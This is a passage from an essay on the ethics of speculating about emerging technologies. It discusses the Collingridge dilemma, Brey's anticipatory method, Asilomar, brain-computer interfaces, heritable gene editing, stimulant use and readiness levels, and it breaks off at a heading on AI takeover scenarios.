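His defence of false alarms has a similar gap. If people build a dam because of a warning and the flood does no damage, whoever gave the warning deserves the credit. The disaster that the polywater alarmists predicted did not happen either, but their warnings did not prevent it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the threat was real.

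### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

Jean-Pierre Dupuy adopts Jonas's concern for the future but thinks precautionary principles are based on a mistaken view of why people fail to act. The view is that people fail to act because they are uncertain, and that more research would help. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy replies that some uncertainty is permanent. For example, an ecosystem may show no sign of trouble until it is past the point of collapse, and nobody can predict a discovery in full without already having made it.

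Dupuy's more important objection is that people fail to act even on what they know, because they cannot believe it. He quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who before 1914 considered war with Germany both probable and impossible. When war came, Bergson was astonished at how easily it became real. Dupuy also cites a finding that communities seem to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist.

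Dupuy blames this disbelief on how people think about time. They normally picture the future as a tree with many branches. A warning describes one branch, and if people heed it, that branch never becomes real. This makes it hard to take the catastrophe seriously beforehand. Dupuy proposes that people instead regard the future as fixed, imagine themselves after the catastrophe, and look back at the present from there. He calls this attitude enlightened doomsaying.

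In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy illustrates it with a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of warning people about a flood that never comes, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to Noah's workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

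Dupuy himself raises the obvious objection that the method contradicts itself. If the carpenter and his friends prevent the catastrophe, it was never part of the future, so they were wrong to regard it as fixed. Dupuy answers by adding the words "barring an accident". He says people should imagine a future terrible enough to make them prevent it, but leave a very small weight, ε, for the possibility that prevention fails. The catastrophe then remains part of the future as an accident, and he holds that prevention works only because ε is greater than zero.

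It is hard to see what ε could be. If it is an ordinary small probability, people who believe in a branching future can accept it too, without a new theory of time. Dupuy rejects this reading, and he and Grinbaum deny that ε is the objective probability of the catastrophe. But then it is unclear how someone can sincerely regard an event as inevitable while working to prevent it. Their example is the head of the London police, who said in 2004 that a terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it did not. Most listeners would have taken him to mean that an attack was very likely and that he would do his best to prevent it, which makes sense if the future is open.

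Dupuy's advice to imagine that a disaster has already happened may still be useful psychologically, because it could make the disaster easier to believe in, though Dupuy and Grinbaum warn that people become paralysed if the future they imagine is beyond repair. But the advice applies only after someone has decided which disasters to believe in. Dupuy developed it mainly for dangers that he thinks experts already understand, above all climate change, where he says there is little or no uncertainty. Speculative technologies often present the opposite problem, because a vivid story can make people believe in a danger for which there is hardly any evidence. Someone in 1969 who imagined that polywater had already filled the oceans would have felt the urgency Dupuy hopes for without having any better reason to think that polywater existed.

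## The argument for doing ethics before a design is fixed

Another defence of speculative ethics appeals to timing, and it applies to ordinary harms as well as disasters. Engineers can change a technology most easily while they are still designing it, but at that stage hardly anyone knows how it will affect society. If ethicists wait for the effects to appear, their advice may come too late to influence the design.

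### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early in its life, and that once people know them, the technology is hard to change. People now call this the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his remark that by the time harmful consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

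*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only when people build it into products, use it on a large scale and organise social and economic life around it. The same process makes the technology hard to change. One of Collingridge's examples is electricity supply. Planners who fear shortages forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, so the forecast comes true. Another large power station then looks like a safer choice than saving energy or building many small generators.

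The dilemma supports an argument for speculative ethics:

1. The cost of changing a technology rises as it matures.
2. So people can prevent some harms only at an early stage, or far more cheaply then than later.
3. At that stage nobody can observe the harms, so anyone who wants to prevent them has to rely on ideas about what will happen.
4. Some of those ideas will go beyond what anyone has established.
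5. So people who refuse to speculate at all will miss some chances to prevent harm.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay similarly argues that recent experience with digital technology has shown that merely reacting is not enough, and that ethicists should try to shape AI systems in advance.

The argument is convincing for technologies that somebody is already designing, although the cost of changing a design does not always rise steeply. A reservoir is hard to move once a city has built it, but a company can often correct software with an update. The argument gives much less support to the work Nordmann attacked. In 2007 nobody had a design for a thought-reading machine that an ethicist could have improved, so early advice could at most have affected which research to fund.

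The dilemma also contains an objection to the argument. Collingridge thought people usually know too little about a technology early on to justify controlling it, and a regulator who acts on a bad guess may spend money solving the wrong problem.

### When acting early pays

Suppose, for illustration, that a design change would prevent some problem, and that it costs 1 unit now but 20 once the technology is in wide use. Someone who acts now pays 1 whether or not the problem would have occurred, while someone who waits pays 20 only if it occurs. If the probability of the problem is *p*, the expected cost of waiting is 20*p*, so acting now is cheaper on average if *p* exceeds 5%.

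This assumes that people know early on which change to make. If the early change has only a 25% chance of being the right one, making it costs 1 and still leaves a 75% chance of having to pay 20 later if the problem occurs. When the probability of the problem is *p*, the expected cost is 1 + 15*p* for acting early and 20*p* for waiting, so acting early is cheaper only if *p* exceeds 20%.

| Chance that the early change is the right one | Acting early pays if the problem's probability exceeds |
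| --- | --- |
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 5% | 100%, so never |

Ignorance therefore weakens the case for acting early but does not refute it. If a problem has a 30% probability, it is worth making a change even though it will probably turn out to be a mistake. But people who have almost no idea what to change should wait, even if they are sure something will go wrong.

The example leaves out permanent harms, which could make the late cost far more than 20. It also leaves out the possibility that an early change makes a useful product worse, which would add to the early cost of 1.

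The value of early ethical research depends heavily on how much it improves the chance of choosing the right change. With the same numbers and a probability of 10%, waiting has an expected cost of 2, which is better than the expected cost of 2.5 for a change with a 25% chance of being right. If a study could identify the right change, acting early would cost only 1 plus the cost of the study, which beats waiting as long as the study costs less than 1. But a study that raised the chance of being right only to 50% would be useless here, because acting early would then have an expected cost of 2, the same as waiting.

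### Brey's three levels

The philosopher Philip Brey designed a method for making better guesses. Brey (2012) observes in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* that a cautious ethicist could study only features that will appear in nearly every use of a technology. For example, people knew nuclear power stations would produce radioactive waste before anyone built one. Brey thinks this approach is reliable but misses too much, so he adds forecasts of particular products and uses. His method, anticipatory technology ethics, has three levels.

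| Level | What the ethicist studies | Example of what the ethicist can say | Main source of knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | A family of related techniques | Nuclear energy will leave radioactive waste, whatever the reactor looks like | Engineers |
| Artifact | A type of device or procedure | Smartphones store and pass on their users' locations | Existing forecasts and panels of experts |
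| Application | A device in a particular use or setting | A drug may cause cancer more often in some groups of patients, or after long use | The same, plus details of the users and the setting |

For the artifact and application levels, Brey wants ethicists to begin with existing forecasts and then consult engineers, historians and sociologists of technology, and marketing experts. They may take ideas from company documents or even science fiction, if they then check whether the ideas are feasible. If this does not tell them enough, they should make their own forecasts. They could ask, for instance, what new tissues people might grow by combining nanomaterials with tissue engineering, and whether hospitals would want them. Because unwanted products matter too, Brey also recommends looking specifically for possible harm, such as the abuse of brain implants in psychiatry.

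The ethical analysis has two stages. In the identification stage, the ethicist turns each value into conditions that people can check. Brey describes information privacy as the right to control access to personal information about oneself, so the ethicist can ask whether a system that tracks people's behaviour through sensors in their surroundings would let them exercise that control. A checklist of harms, rights, justice and well-being helps the ethicist avoid overlooking a value. Brey admits that any checklist is incomplete (most would omit the possible rights of robots), so he also recommends reading the literature and asking the people the technology would affect.

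In the evaluation stage, the ethicist judges how serious each issue is, how likely it is to become significant, and whether it conflicts with other values. For example, tracking people's behaviour might reduce their privacy but improve their security. The ethicist can then advise designers or governments, or propose how to divide responsibility among designers, retailers, officials and users.

The method makes it easier to see how speculative a claim is. Claims about a technology as a whole are usually the most reliable, because many of them follow from what the technology is. But they are often of little use to a designer, since a problem shared by every possible design bears on whether to develop the technology at all. Claims about applications can help a designer decide what to change, but they depend on guesses about who will use the product and how. The most useful advice is therefore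 often the least certain, which is a form of the Collingridge dilemma. Ethicists can't avoid the dilemma by considering only the technology as a whole if, as Brey thinks, specific issues may matter more. He considers nuclear weapons, for example, a graver issue than anything about nuclear technology in general.

Brey concedes that forecasters will miss many products and predict some that never appear. His evaluation stage also omits how much harder a problem would be to fix later, which the argument from timing makes important. A serious problem that would be just as easy to fix in ten years can wait, while a smaller one that is about to become permanent may need attention now.

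A different worry is that people's values may change before the technology arrives. Brey discusses Marianne Boenink and colleagues, who argue that privacy may matter less to people in a society where personal information is everywhere. An ethicist who judges a future device by present values might then apply standards its users no longer hold. Brey replies that ethics should identify what is right, which may differ from what people will come to accept. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help an ethicist whose own values later generations would have good reason to revise.

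### Continuous work and early groundwork

In *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2009, first published in 2005), Moor argued that technological outcomes are not inevitable, because people can collectively choose which technologies to have and how to use them. Moor wanted ethicists and scientists to work together on ethics before, during and after a technology's development, rather than judging it once at the start or waiting until it is finished.

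Continuous work is valuable when people learn what they need to know before the cost of change has risen very far. Suppose that after five years people can tell whether the problem is real and how to solve it, and that the change costs 4 by then. The expected cost of waiting five years is 4*p*. Acting immediately would be worthwhile only if *p* exceeded 25%, even if the early change were certain to be right. But if nobody learns anything until the cost has reached 20, observing closely during the first five years makes no difference.

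David Sanford Horner doubts that forecasters can fill "policy vacuums", Moor's term for situations where a new technology leaves people without suitable rules. Horner points to imperfect information, sudden discontinuities, technologies that backfire, and the "Oedipus effect", in which a prediction changes the events it is about. These are good reasons not to write detailed rules years in advance. They count less against Moor's proposal to keep revising ethical judgements, because people can correct a mistaken forecast as they go. People can even issue a warning to produce the Oedipus effect, hoping that engineers will remove the danger.

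Another reason to start early, according to Johnson and Romanis, is that foundational questions take time. They think speculation lets ethicists work these out before practical decisions become urgent. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online platform where members of the public judged what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid hurting someone, such as whether to protect its passenger or the pedestrians in front of it.

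The example gives them only limited support. The platform collected opinions, but someone would still have to argue that cars should follow those opinions. Johnson and Romanis also report that court cases up to 2023 mostly concerned the responsibility of human drivers, because most of the systems on the road still needed a driver. A different question therefore became urgent before the one the platform had prepared people for.

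Defenders of speculative ethics have a better example in brain organoids, miniature brain-like organs that scientists grow from stem cells. Scientists who want to know whether an organoid could be conscious need a theory of consciousness, and philosophers can't produce one at short notice. Earlier work on consciousness is useful even though most of it wasn't about organoids. Such work rarely settles a question, but it can remove confusions and show which facts matter. It also remains useful when a design changes, since an account of why consciousness matters would apply to organoids however scientists grew them.

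### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and grow the resulting molecules in bacteria. They did not know whether some of the new organisms would cause disease or damage ecosystems if they escaped. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in certain experiments and an international meeting on the hazards. Scientists voluntarily postponed the experiments. The meeting took place in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*).

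According to the summary statement of the Asilomar Conference, the new techniques had no practical application yet, and their hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. The participants nevertheless agreed that most of the work should resume with safeguards. They defined four levels of risk, with precautions ranging from ordinary rules, such as not eating in the laboratory, to working behind airlocks and showering before leaving. They wanted protection to be stricter at the beginning and revised regularly as they learned more. They ruled out some experiments for the time being, including cloning DNA that contained toxin genes.

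The participants also recommended redesigning the experiments. Scientists would use bacteria that could not survive in natural environments and put the new DNA into viruses or plasmids (small loops of DNA) that could grow only in specified hosts. The participants thought this could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude, but insisted that scientists test the weakened organisms before relying on them.

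This design made ignorance much less of a problem. Nobody had to know which disease an escaped organism might cause, because an organism that soon dies outside the laboratory is unlikely to spread any disease. In terms of the earlier calculation, the change had a good chance of being right even though nobody could say exactly what the problem was. The change was also cheap, since no industry depended on the old methods yet.

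The case supports early ethical work on a technique that scientists already have. It gives less support to work on remote scenarios, because the participants were deciding which experiments to do next. They mentioned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems in the longer term, but did not try to work out what they would be. It is also unclear how much harm the safeguards prevented. Hansson thinks massive evidence now confirms that scientists were right to lift the moratorium. If the danger was always small, the pause may have prevented no harm. But given what people knew in 1974, delaying some experiments for seven months was reasonable.

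Hansson calls the argument that people should investigate technologies before they arrive "quite sound". But he objects that precautions can stay in place after the reasons for them are gone, as the lifetime bans on blood donation did. Decades after the moratorium ended, he found that activists still described genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown and potentially disastrous effects, and that much of the ethical literature on biotechnology still took the same view. Hansson (2016), in *How to be Cautious but Open to Learning*, had already called for updated laws on genetically modified organisms. He argued that authorities should strengthen precautions if a danger turns out to be greater than they suspected, and reduce or lift them if it turns out to be smaller.

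The moratorium largely followed that rule. The committee that called for the pause also called for a meeting to reconsider it, and scientists lifted it once they had agreed on safeguards. The fears lasted much longer, as did the laws that Hansson considers outdated, but no review was scheduled for either.

His complaint still matters for anyone deciding whether to act early. Suppose the early change costs 1 to make and 0.1 a year to maintain, and people keep it for 40 years because nobody reviews it. The total cost is 5 instead of 1, so the probability needed to justify acting early rises from 5% to 25%.

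### Keeping technology correctable

Collingridge's remedy for his dilemma was to choose technologies that people can correct after they discover a mistake, rather than to try harder to predict their effects. Genus and Stirling observe that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging deeply with the rest of his work.

A technology is correctable if people can discover mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply. Collingridge treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs that a technology would be hard to correct. He applied these to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the Space Shuttle. He preferred to take small steps and keep several options open, and thought people should avoid decisions they could not take in small steps. He also wanted public debate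 about a technology to continue after its introduction, partly because he expected experts to be too optimistic about the projects of governments and large organisations.

This approach is a serious rival to prediction because it can help with problems that nobody has thought of. Suppose a technology might have ten different problems, each with a 2% probability and a cost of 20 to correct late. Preventing any one of them early costs 1 and saves only 0.4 on average, so no single early change is worthwhile. Now suppose a more flexible design costs 1 extra and reduces the cost of correcting any of the problems from 20 to 4. The expected number of problems is 0.2, so flexibility saves 3.2 on average and is worthwhile even if nobody can list the ten problems.

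But paying for flexibility involves a rough forecast. Small units often lose the economies of scale of large ones, and people need some idea of how likely and how costly mistakes are to decide whether that loss is worth it. If the technology had only one possible problem, again with a probability of 2%, the flexible design would save 0.32 and not be worth its price.

People also need some idea of what to monitor, and they may misjudge a problem even after they notice it. Genus and Stirling mention Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge was right to want more criticism of experts, but critics also have to suspect a particular harm before they can look for it.

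Keeping a technology correctable takes less foresight than predicting what will go wrong with it. The plans for a power station show that it will take ten years to build and will need its own infrastructure, and similar projects show how hard such things are to change. Nordmann could accept this kind of reasoning, because it starts from present conditions. Genus and Stirling cite a later paper of his, from 2014, to support searching for alternative scenarios and technical options rather than for comprehensive knowledge of the future.

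Keeping a technology correctable takes the most foresight when the first serious mistake might be impossible to correct. AI takeover would be an extreme case, because people would lose the power to correct anything. A less extreme case is the release of a harmful microbe that thrives outside the laboratory, since nobody can recall it once it has spread. An escape of weakened bacteria is easier to correct, because they die out without anyone having to find them. But the scientists at Asilomar saw the need for such bacteria only because they had imagined an escape that had not happened.

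## How past speculation fared and how to do it responsibly

The case for acting early depends on how well people can guess where a technology is going. Some of the guesses that Nordmann and his critics argued about are now old enough to check.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Participants in an exploratory workshop on brain-computer interfaces noted that paralysed patients spelling out words on a screen by concentrating could transmit 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002. At a similar rate of progress, they wrote, interfaces might be about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann called the therapeutic progress impressive, but thought the extrapolation drew its credibility from Moore's Law. He added that, by the same reasoning, everyone would be communicating faster than ever by 2025.

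The arithmetic supports his suspicion. He equates 40 bits with five letters, so natural speech, at about 160 words a minute, is roughly 7,700 bits a minute. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, it would have reached only about 170 bits a minute by 2020, or four words. If it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have matched speech by about 2013. To match speech in 2020, it had to double every 22 months, close to the two years usually given for Moore's Law. The participants may have borrowed that pace from the computer industry or just picked a round date.

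Brain-computer interfaces did not arrive by the predicted date. The table lists four later results, each from one person who could no longer speak intelligibly. Electrodes on or in the brain recorded activity while the person tried to speak.

| Year | Team | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | University of California, San Francisco | 15 | 50 | 26% |
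| 2023 | Stanford University | 62 | 125,000 | 24% |
| 2023 | University of California, San Francisco | 78 | 1,024 | 25% |
| 2024 | University of California, Davis | 32 | 125,000 | 2.5% |

The speed was less than a tenth of natural speech in 2021 and about half in 2023. The more accurate Davis interface was slower at first, but in 2025 the team reported that the same man was using it at home at about 56 words a minute. By Nordmann's way of counting, the fastest result in the table is about 3,700 bits a minute, so the speed had doubled roughly every two and a half years since 2006. The workshop was wrong about the date, but dismissing the whole idea because of the bad extrapolation would have been a bigger mistake.

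Nordmann had another objection, which has held up better. He denied that any existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts. A thought has meaning, and scientists had spent centuries trying to locate thoughts in the brain without clear success. Speech interfaces mostly avoid this problem by detecting the activity that occurs when someone tries to move their lips, tongue and larynx, and converting it into sounds or words. The user decides what to say and has to try to say it, so even a very fast speech interface does not read thoughts.

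The boundary has become less clear since then. In 2025 researchers at Stanford reported decoding sentences that volunteers with implants only imagined saying, with up to 74% of the words correct. The decoder also sometimes picked up numbers while people counted silently. The researchers tested safeguards, including a password the user had to imagine before decoding started. Inner speech is only part of thinking, and these volunteers had agreed to surgery and helped train the decoder. Even so, the accidental disclosure of private words had become a practical design problem less than 20 years after Nordmann complained about ethicists who worried about mind-reading. It isn't clear that the engineers needed those ethicists to notice the problem.

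### Heritable gene editing

In November 2018 the world learned that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in China, had edited the genomes of twin girls when they were embryos. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV by disabling the CCR5 gene. Any children they have could inherit the changes.

Ethicists had long discussed this possibility, so it is a good test of whether such discussion helps. In *Lessons for the Future?* (2014), Ari Schick observed that bioethicists had been turning to possible future biotechnologies for more than a decade, although few of these technologies had yet got very far. After the births, Schick asked in the title of a 2019 *NanoEthics* paper what counts as "success" in speculative and anticipatory ethics. The answer depends on whether ethicists were supposed to predict the event, have good arguments ready, or prevent anyone from acting too soon.

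The discussion predicted the substance of the debate fairly well but the timing badly. Noema's *Gene Editing Is Now Outpacing Ethics* describes the recent debate over inherited changes as a repeat of one from the 1980s. Yet the births surprised people working on the subject. In July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, had called for meticulous research, broad public debate and carefully designed governance. Issues in Science and Technology's *Three Venues for Discussing Human Gene Editing* reports that news of the births a few months later overturned most people's expectations about the pace, order and context of innovation.

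They had less excuse for surprise than this suggests. Bioethics Today's *What to Expect when Expecting CRISPR Baby Number Four* lists the earlier experiments. One team had edited nonviable human embryos to knock out a gene, and another had introduced a variant of CCR5 that protects against HIV. A team in the United States had then corrected a mutation that causes heart disease in viable embryos, which they later destroyed. By 2017, therefore, anyone who followed the laboratory work had specific reasons to expect that somebody would try to start a pregnancy, and preparing for that did not require the kind of speculation Nordmann attacked.

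Ethicists also had plenty of arguments ready. Two years before the births, Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu (2016) had examined the main objections in *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing* and concluded that pursuing the technique to prevent disease was morally desirable. According to *Ethics parallel research*, the debate was rich in arguments from the beginning but produced no consensus on how to proceed. People disagreed about the moral status of embryos, the rights and duties of parents, and the value of having genetically related children.

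However, hardly any of these disagreements mattered to the case that arose. The embryos were healthy, nobody knew whether the procedure was safe, and clinics already had other ways to prevent a father from passing HIV to his child. Savulescu, who had argued in favour of germline editing, called the experiment monstrous. Ethicists had mostly debated whether people may ever edit embryos, but the urgent problem was how to stop someone from doing it badly and in secret.

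They did not prevent He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment. Greely (2019) judged the response of science's leaders insufficient and wanted them to deter similar experiments, ensure that such plans are disclosed, and show humility. Disclosure had clearly been lacking, since several American scientists knew of He's plans and did not make them public. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, which may deter others but cannot undo the edits.

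The discussion may even have done some harm. Hurlbut gave the talk *Principles for Moving Forward, Lessons from Looking Back* at the international summit on genome editing that opened just after the news broke. His example of a self-fulfilling prophecy was the claim that germline editing is going to happen and that it is naive to think otherwise. If scientists and ethicists keep repeating this, a researcher may conclude that the only open question is who will be first. Greely's report that He Jiankui expected to be hailed as a hero fits Hurlbut's suspicion, but it does not show that anything an ethicist wrote influenced the experiment.

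### Cognitive enhancement

Some healthy students take stimulants such as Ritalin, a treatment for attention deficit disorder, hoping to study better. These drugs have existed for decades, but ethicists have speculated about how well they work and how common their use will become. Racine, Martin and colleagues (2014) reviewed this debate in *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics* and found that it relied on four sets of assumptions.

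The first set of assumptions concerns terminology. Someone who calls the practice "cognitive enhancement" instead of "non-medical use" already suggests that the drugs work. Other assumptions concern whether the drugs work and are safe in healthy people, how many people take them and whether this will make their use normal, and whether society needs new ethical reflection and regulation.

Assumptions about prevalence can easily go wrong. In 2005 Sean McCabe and colleagues published a survey of students at 119 American colleges. About 4% had used prescription stimulants non-medically in the past year, but the rate at individual colleges ranged from zero to 25%. Both numbers are correct, but a writer who quotes only the 25% figure will give readers the impression of an epidemic.

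The impression that many people already use the drugs can affect the moral conclusion, because their use may then look inevitable, and it seems pointless to object to something inevitable. In a passage that Johnson and Romanis quote, Racine and colleagues warn that bioethicists may have implicitly contributed to the argument that stimulant use is socially acceptable because it is inevitable. They think this argument goes well beyond what anyone knows about such use. The argument resembles foreshortening the conditional, but its doubtful step is about how people behave rather than what engineers can build.

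This counts against Nordmann's advice to concentrate on present technologies, because ethicists can be just as credulous about a product already on sale. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives a similar example from digital advertising. Critics who feared that targeted advertisements would turn people into puppets had believed the claims of the companies selling them, although research suggested that the effects were modest at best.

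### What a fair score would require

The three cases give a mixed record, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them, since all three are well known partly because something happened. Household factories that assemble laptops from raw materials, for example, have never arrived, and they rarely come up in discussions of how well ethicists predicted the future.

Suppose ethicists made 200 forecasts and 20 came true. If people still talk about 18 of the 20 successes but only 18 of the 180 failures, anyone who picks cases from memory will find a success rate of 50%, when the true rate is 10%. Choosing cases at random would remove this bias, but three cases would be too few to estimate the rate well. At the usual 95% confidence level, two successes out of three are compatible with any true rate between about 9% and 99%. With 20 successes out of 100, the range narrows to between 13% and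 29%.

A fair test would go roughly like this:

1. Choose the sample by a rule that ignores outcomes, such as every paper on future technologies that certain journals published between 2000 and 2010.
2. Separate forecasts from thought experiments, since a paper that only asks what people value has predicted nothing.
3. Record what each forecast said would happen, by when and how probably, and decide what would count as its coming true before checking.
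4. Compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change.
5. Sample technologies that did have serious effects, and find out how many of them ethicists had missed.

The third step would probably eliminate most of the material. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay points out, it is hard to say anything well grounded and falsifiable about the future, and harder still to find a futurist who is accountable for past predictions. The workshop on brain-computer interfaces, however, specified a speed and a year in its prediction, so we can tell that it was wrong.

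A good score would show only that the speculation was accurate. To find out whether ethical work improved outcomes, researchers would have to compare technologies that received a lot of early ethical attention with similar ones that received little. Speculation with a low score may still be worthwhile. If one warning in ten is right, and heeding it prevents a serious harm with little effort, that may justify the other nine.

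### Grounded speculation

Speculative work has no reliable track record, so readers have to judge it by its methods. Racine and colleagues offer three guideposts. Authors should acknowledge their assumptions and say how much weight they place on them, check those assumptions against research from other disciplines, and take a broad perspective. In the stimulant debate, an ethicist following these guideposts would report the average prevalence along with the maximum, look up trials in healthy people, and ask why students feel they need the drugs.

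Johnson and Romanis call this approach "grounded". A grounded author may reason about things that have not happened, but starts from solid scientific knowledge and says where that knowledge ends. Johnson and Romanis add three requirements of their own.

One way to speculate responsibly is to say plainly that the work is speculative, what it speculates about and why. Johnson and Romanis admit that bioethicists often fail to do this because they have to present an issue as pressing to publish. Their example is editing traits such as intelligence and altruism, which depend on many genes. In 2023 they considered this scientifically impossible with the available tools. An author might still have a good reason to discuss it, for instance to ask whether people would need to become more altruistic before it was safe to make them more intelligent, but should tell readers both that reason and the technical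 limits.

Authors should also avoid technological determinism, which here means treating a development as inevitable and so not asking whether anyone should pursue it. Johnson and Romanis find this fault on both sides of the debate over genetic intervention. They cite Tim Lewens, who called rigid opposition to intervening in inheritance absurd because such interventions are inevitable and pervasive. They also cite opponents of genetic enhancement who assume that one advance must lead to another and finally to a genetic underclass. They suggest that authors briefly explain how their work bears on whether the technology should exist at all.

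The last demand is that authors state their own values. Some have proposed the artificial placenta as a compromise on abortion, since a person could end a pregnancy without the fetus dying. Johnson and Romanis object that this treats abortion as a problem, usually without stating or defending that view. Someone who regards abortion as ordinary healthcare would see no need for a compromise. Johnson and Romanis would like ethicists to follow qualitative researchers, who often publish a short account of who they are and how they came to their subject.

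These demands are sensible but too easy to meet, since an author can write a careful disclaimer in the introduction and ignore it by the conclusion. A better test is whether the recommendation would still hold if readers took the disclaimer seriously. If an author admits that nobody knows whether a device is possible and then calls for a law against it, the admission has not affected the recommendation. Stating assumptions openly does not make them true, though it shows critics which ones to check.

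### Matching the question to the technology

De Jong suggests that the questions ethicists ask about a technology should depend on how far it has developed. The proposal builds on a NASA scale that runs from level 1, basic research, to level 9, a finished product in use. De Jong adds Ethics Readiness Levels, which describe how ready a technology is for detailed ethical scrutiny. Outcomes-oriented ethics assesses a technology's consequences, while meaning-oriented ethics examines the promises, assumptions and concepts that surround it, for example through vision assessment.

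| Technology readiness | What people have | Ethics readiness | Suitable ethical work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Research, up to a proof of concept | Low | Mainly the visions and concepts behind the technology as a whole |
| 4–6 | Tested prototypes | Medium | The same, plus the likely consequences of particular devices and uses |
| 7–9 | A working system, then a product on the market | High | Mainly detailed study of consequences |

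On this view, it is never too early to do ethics, though it can be too early to ask a particular question. The scale also offers a way round the Collingridge dilemma, because ethicists can start work at once without guessing at effects nobody can foresee yet.

de Jong tries the scale out on quantum technologies. In 2025 quantum computing belonged at levels 1 to 3, so ethicists should mostly have been asking who was making promises about it, what they assumed and who stood to gain. If engineers produced a prototype that they could scale up, computing would move to the middle levels, and ethicists could start to compare particular uses and ask who would have access. Once reliable machines were in ordinary use, they could study what the machines actually did to people.

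De Jong found that the existing debate did not follow this pattern. Ethicists wrote mainly about the outcomes of quantum computing and quantum communication, both still at an early stage. They paid relatively little attention to quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to improve measurements and was already close to being used in various applications. This is a fairly clear example of the misplaced attention that Nordmann complained about, although de Jong's finding is based on an impression of the literature, not a count.

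The threat to encryption is an exception. De Jong thinks it may be severe enough to justify studying it early, provided that people have well-supported expectations about the technology. De Jong calls the scale a rule of thumb and asks anyone who departs from it to argue for the exception.

The reason is partly severity and partly timing. A spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years and needs 8 years to replace its encryption. If a code-breaking machine arrives in 15 years, records sent just before the replacement will become readable three years too early. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's general rule is that people are already late if the time data must stay secret, plus the time needed to change the encryption, exceeds the time until the machine exists. Urgency therefore depends on both how mature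 the technology is and how long the response takes, but the readiness scale measures only maturity.

The scale has other limits. Stimulants are at level 9, yet ethicists still speculated about their effects, so a mature technology does not guarantee well-founded ethics. The scale also assumes that developers take one stage at a time, but He Jiankui went from laboratory experiments on embryos almost directly to live births, without the testing that normally comes in between. For technologies that one person or a small group can use, ethicists have to ask how easily someone could skip the middle levels.

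### Being ready for surprises

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* (2014), Nordmann questioned whether preparing for the future requires any knowledge of it. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power plant, pilots practise for engine failure in a thunderstorm, and learner drivers watch for a ball rolling into the street with a child running after it. They are preparing for accidents that can happen in the world as it is, so they don't have to predict a new era. Such preparation works best with adaptable institutions and quick learning. Nordmann's list of such surprises includes somebody cloning a human being, so the gene-edited twins would probably fit on it too.

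He contrasts this with trying to foresee a world that new technology has transformed. As in 2007, he thinks it is paternalistic to judge a technology on behalf of people whose values it will have changed. He calls it incoherent to try to work out what mind-reading will mean for privacy, since this would require knowing how society will develop in the meantime. He also thinks that focusing too much on the future makes people overlook what is already happening. His example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers who expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from.

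Nordmann again makes exceptions for thought experiments and climate change. Much of his argument is persuasive. In 2018 scientists had enough arguments about gene editing but lacked a reliable way to report a colleague's dangerous plan. A reporting system would have been useful whatever the plan was, and setting one up would not have required any forecast about embryos.

Nordmann overstates the contrast between responding and anticipating, however. Firefighters cannot train for everything, so someone has to choose which scenarios they prepare for. Nordmann says people know these accidents can happen because versions of them have happened before, but much speculation about technology also combines familiar elements. By 2017, for example, scientists had edited human embryos, and clinics had been transferring embryos to the womb for decades.

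The charge of paternalism would also count against building sea walls for people living in 2100. Nobody can fully predict their values either, but that is no reason to let their cities flood. Rueda, Segers and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing*, draw attention to the same uncertainty about future moral views. This uncertainty is a good reason to avoid rules that later generations can't revise, but it doesn't justify making no provision at all.

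Anticipating a problem also doesn't always require picturing a whole society. The Stanford researchers who tested an imagined password needed to know only that their decoder might pick up words its user did not mean to share. An ethicist could have stated that concern conditionally in 2014, without any view about how people would live by the time such a decoder existed.

Nordmann's advice is weakest when the harm begins before the technology arrives. He lists quantum computers among the technologies that exist only as hopes and promises, and says people would be ill-advised to anticipate a future in which such dreams come true. Someone who followed this advice could still recommend that organisations learn to replace their encryption quickly, which would protect them against any newly discovered flaw, whether or not it involved quantum computers. But once a quantum computer can break the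 old encryption, replacing it will protect only new messages, and anyone who recorded the earlier ones will be able to read them.

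## How speculative AI takeover scenarios are now

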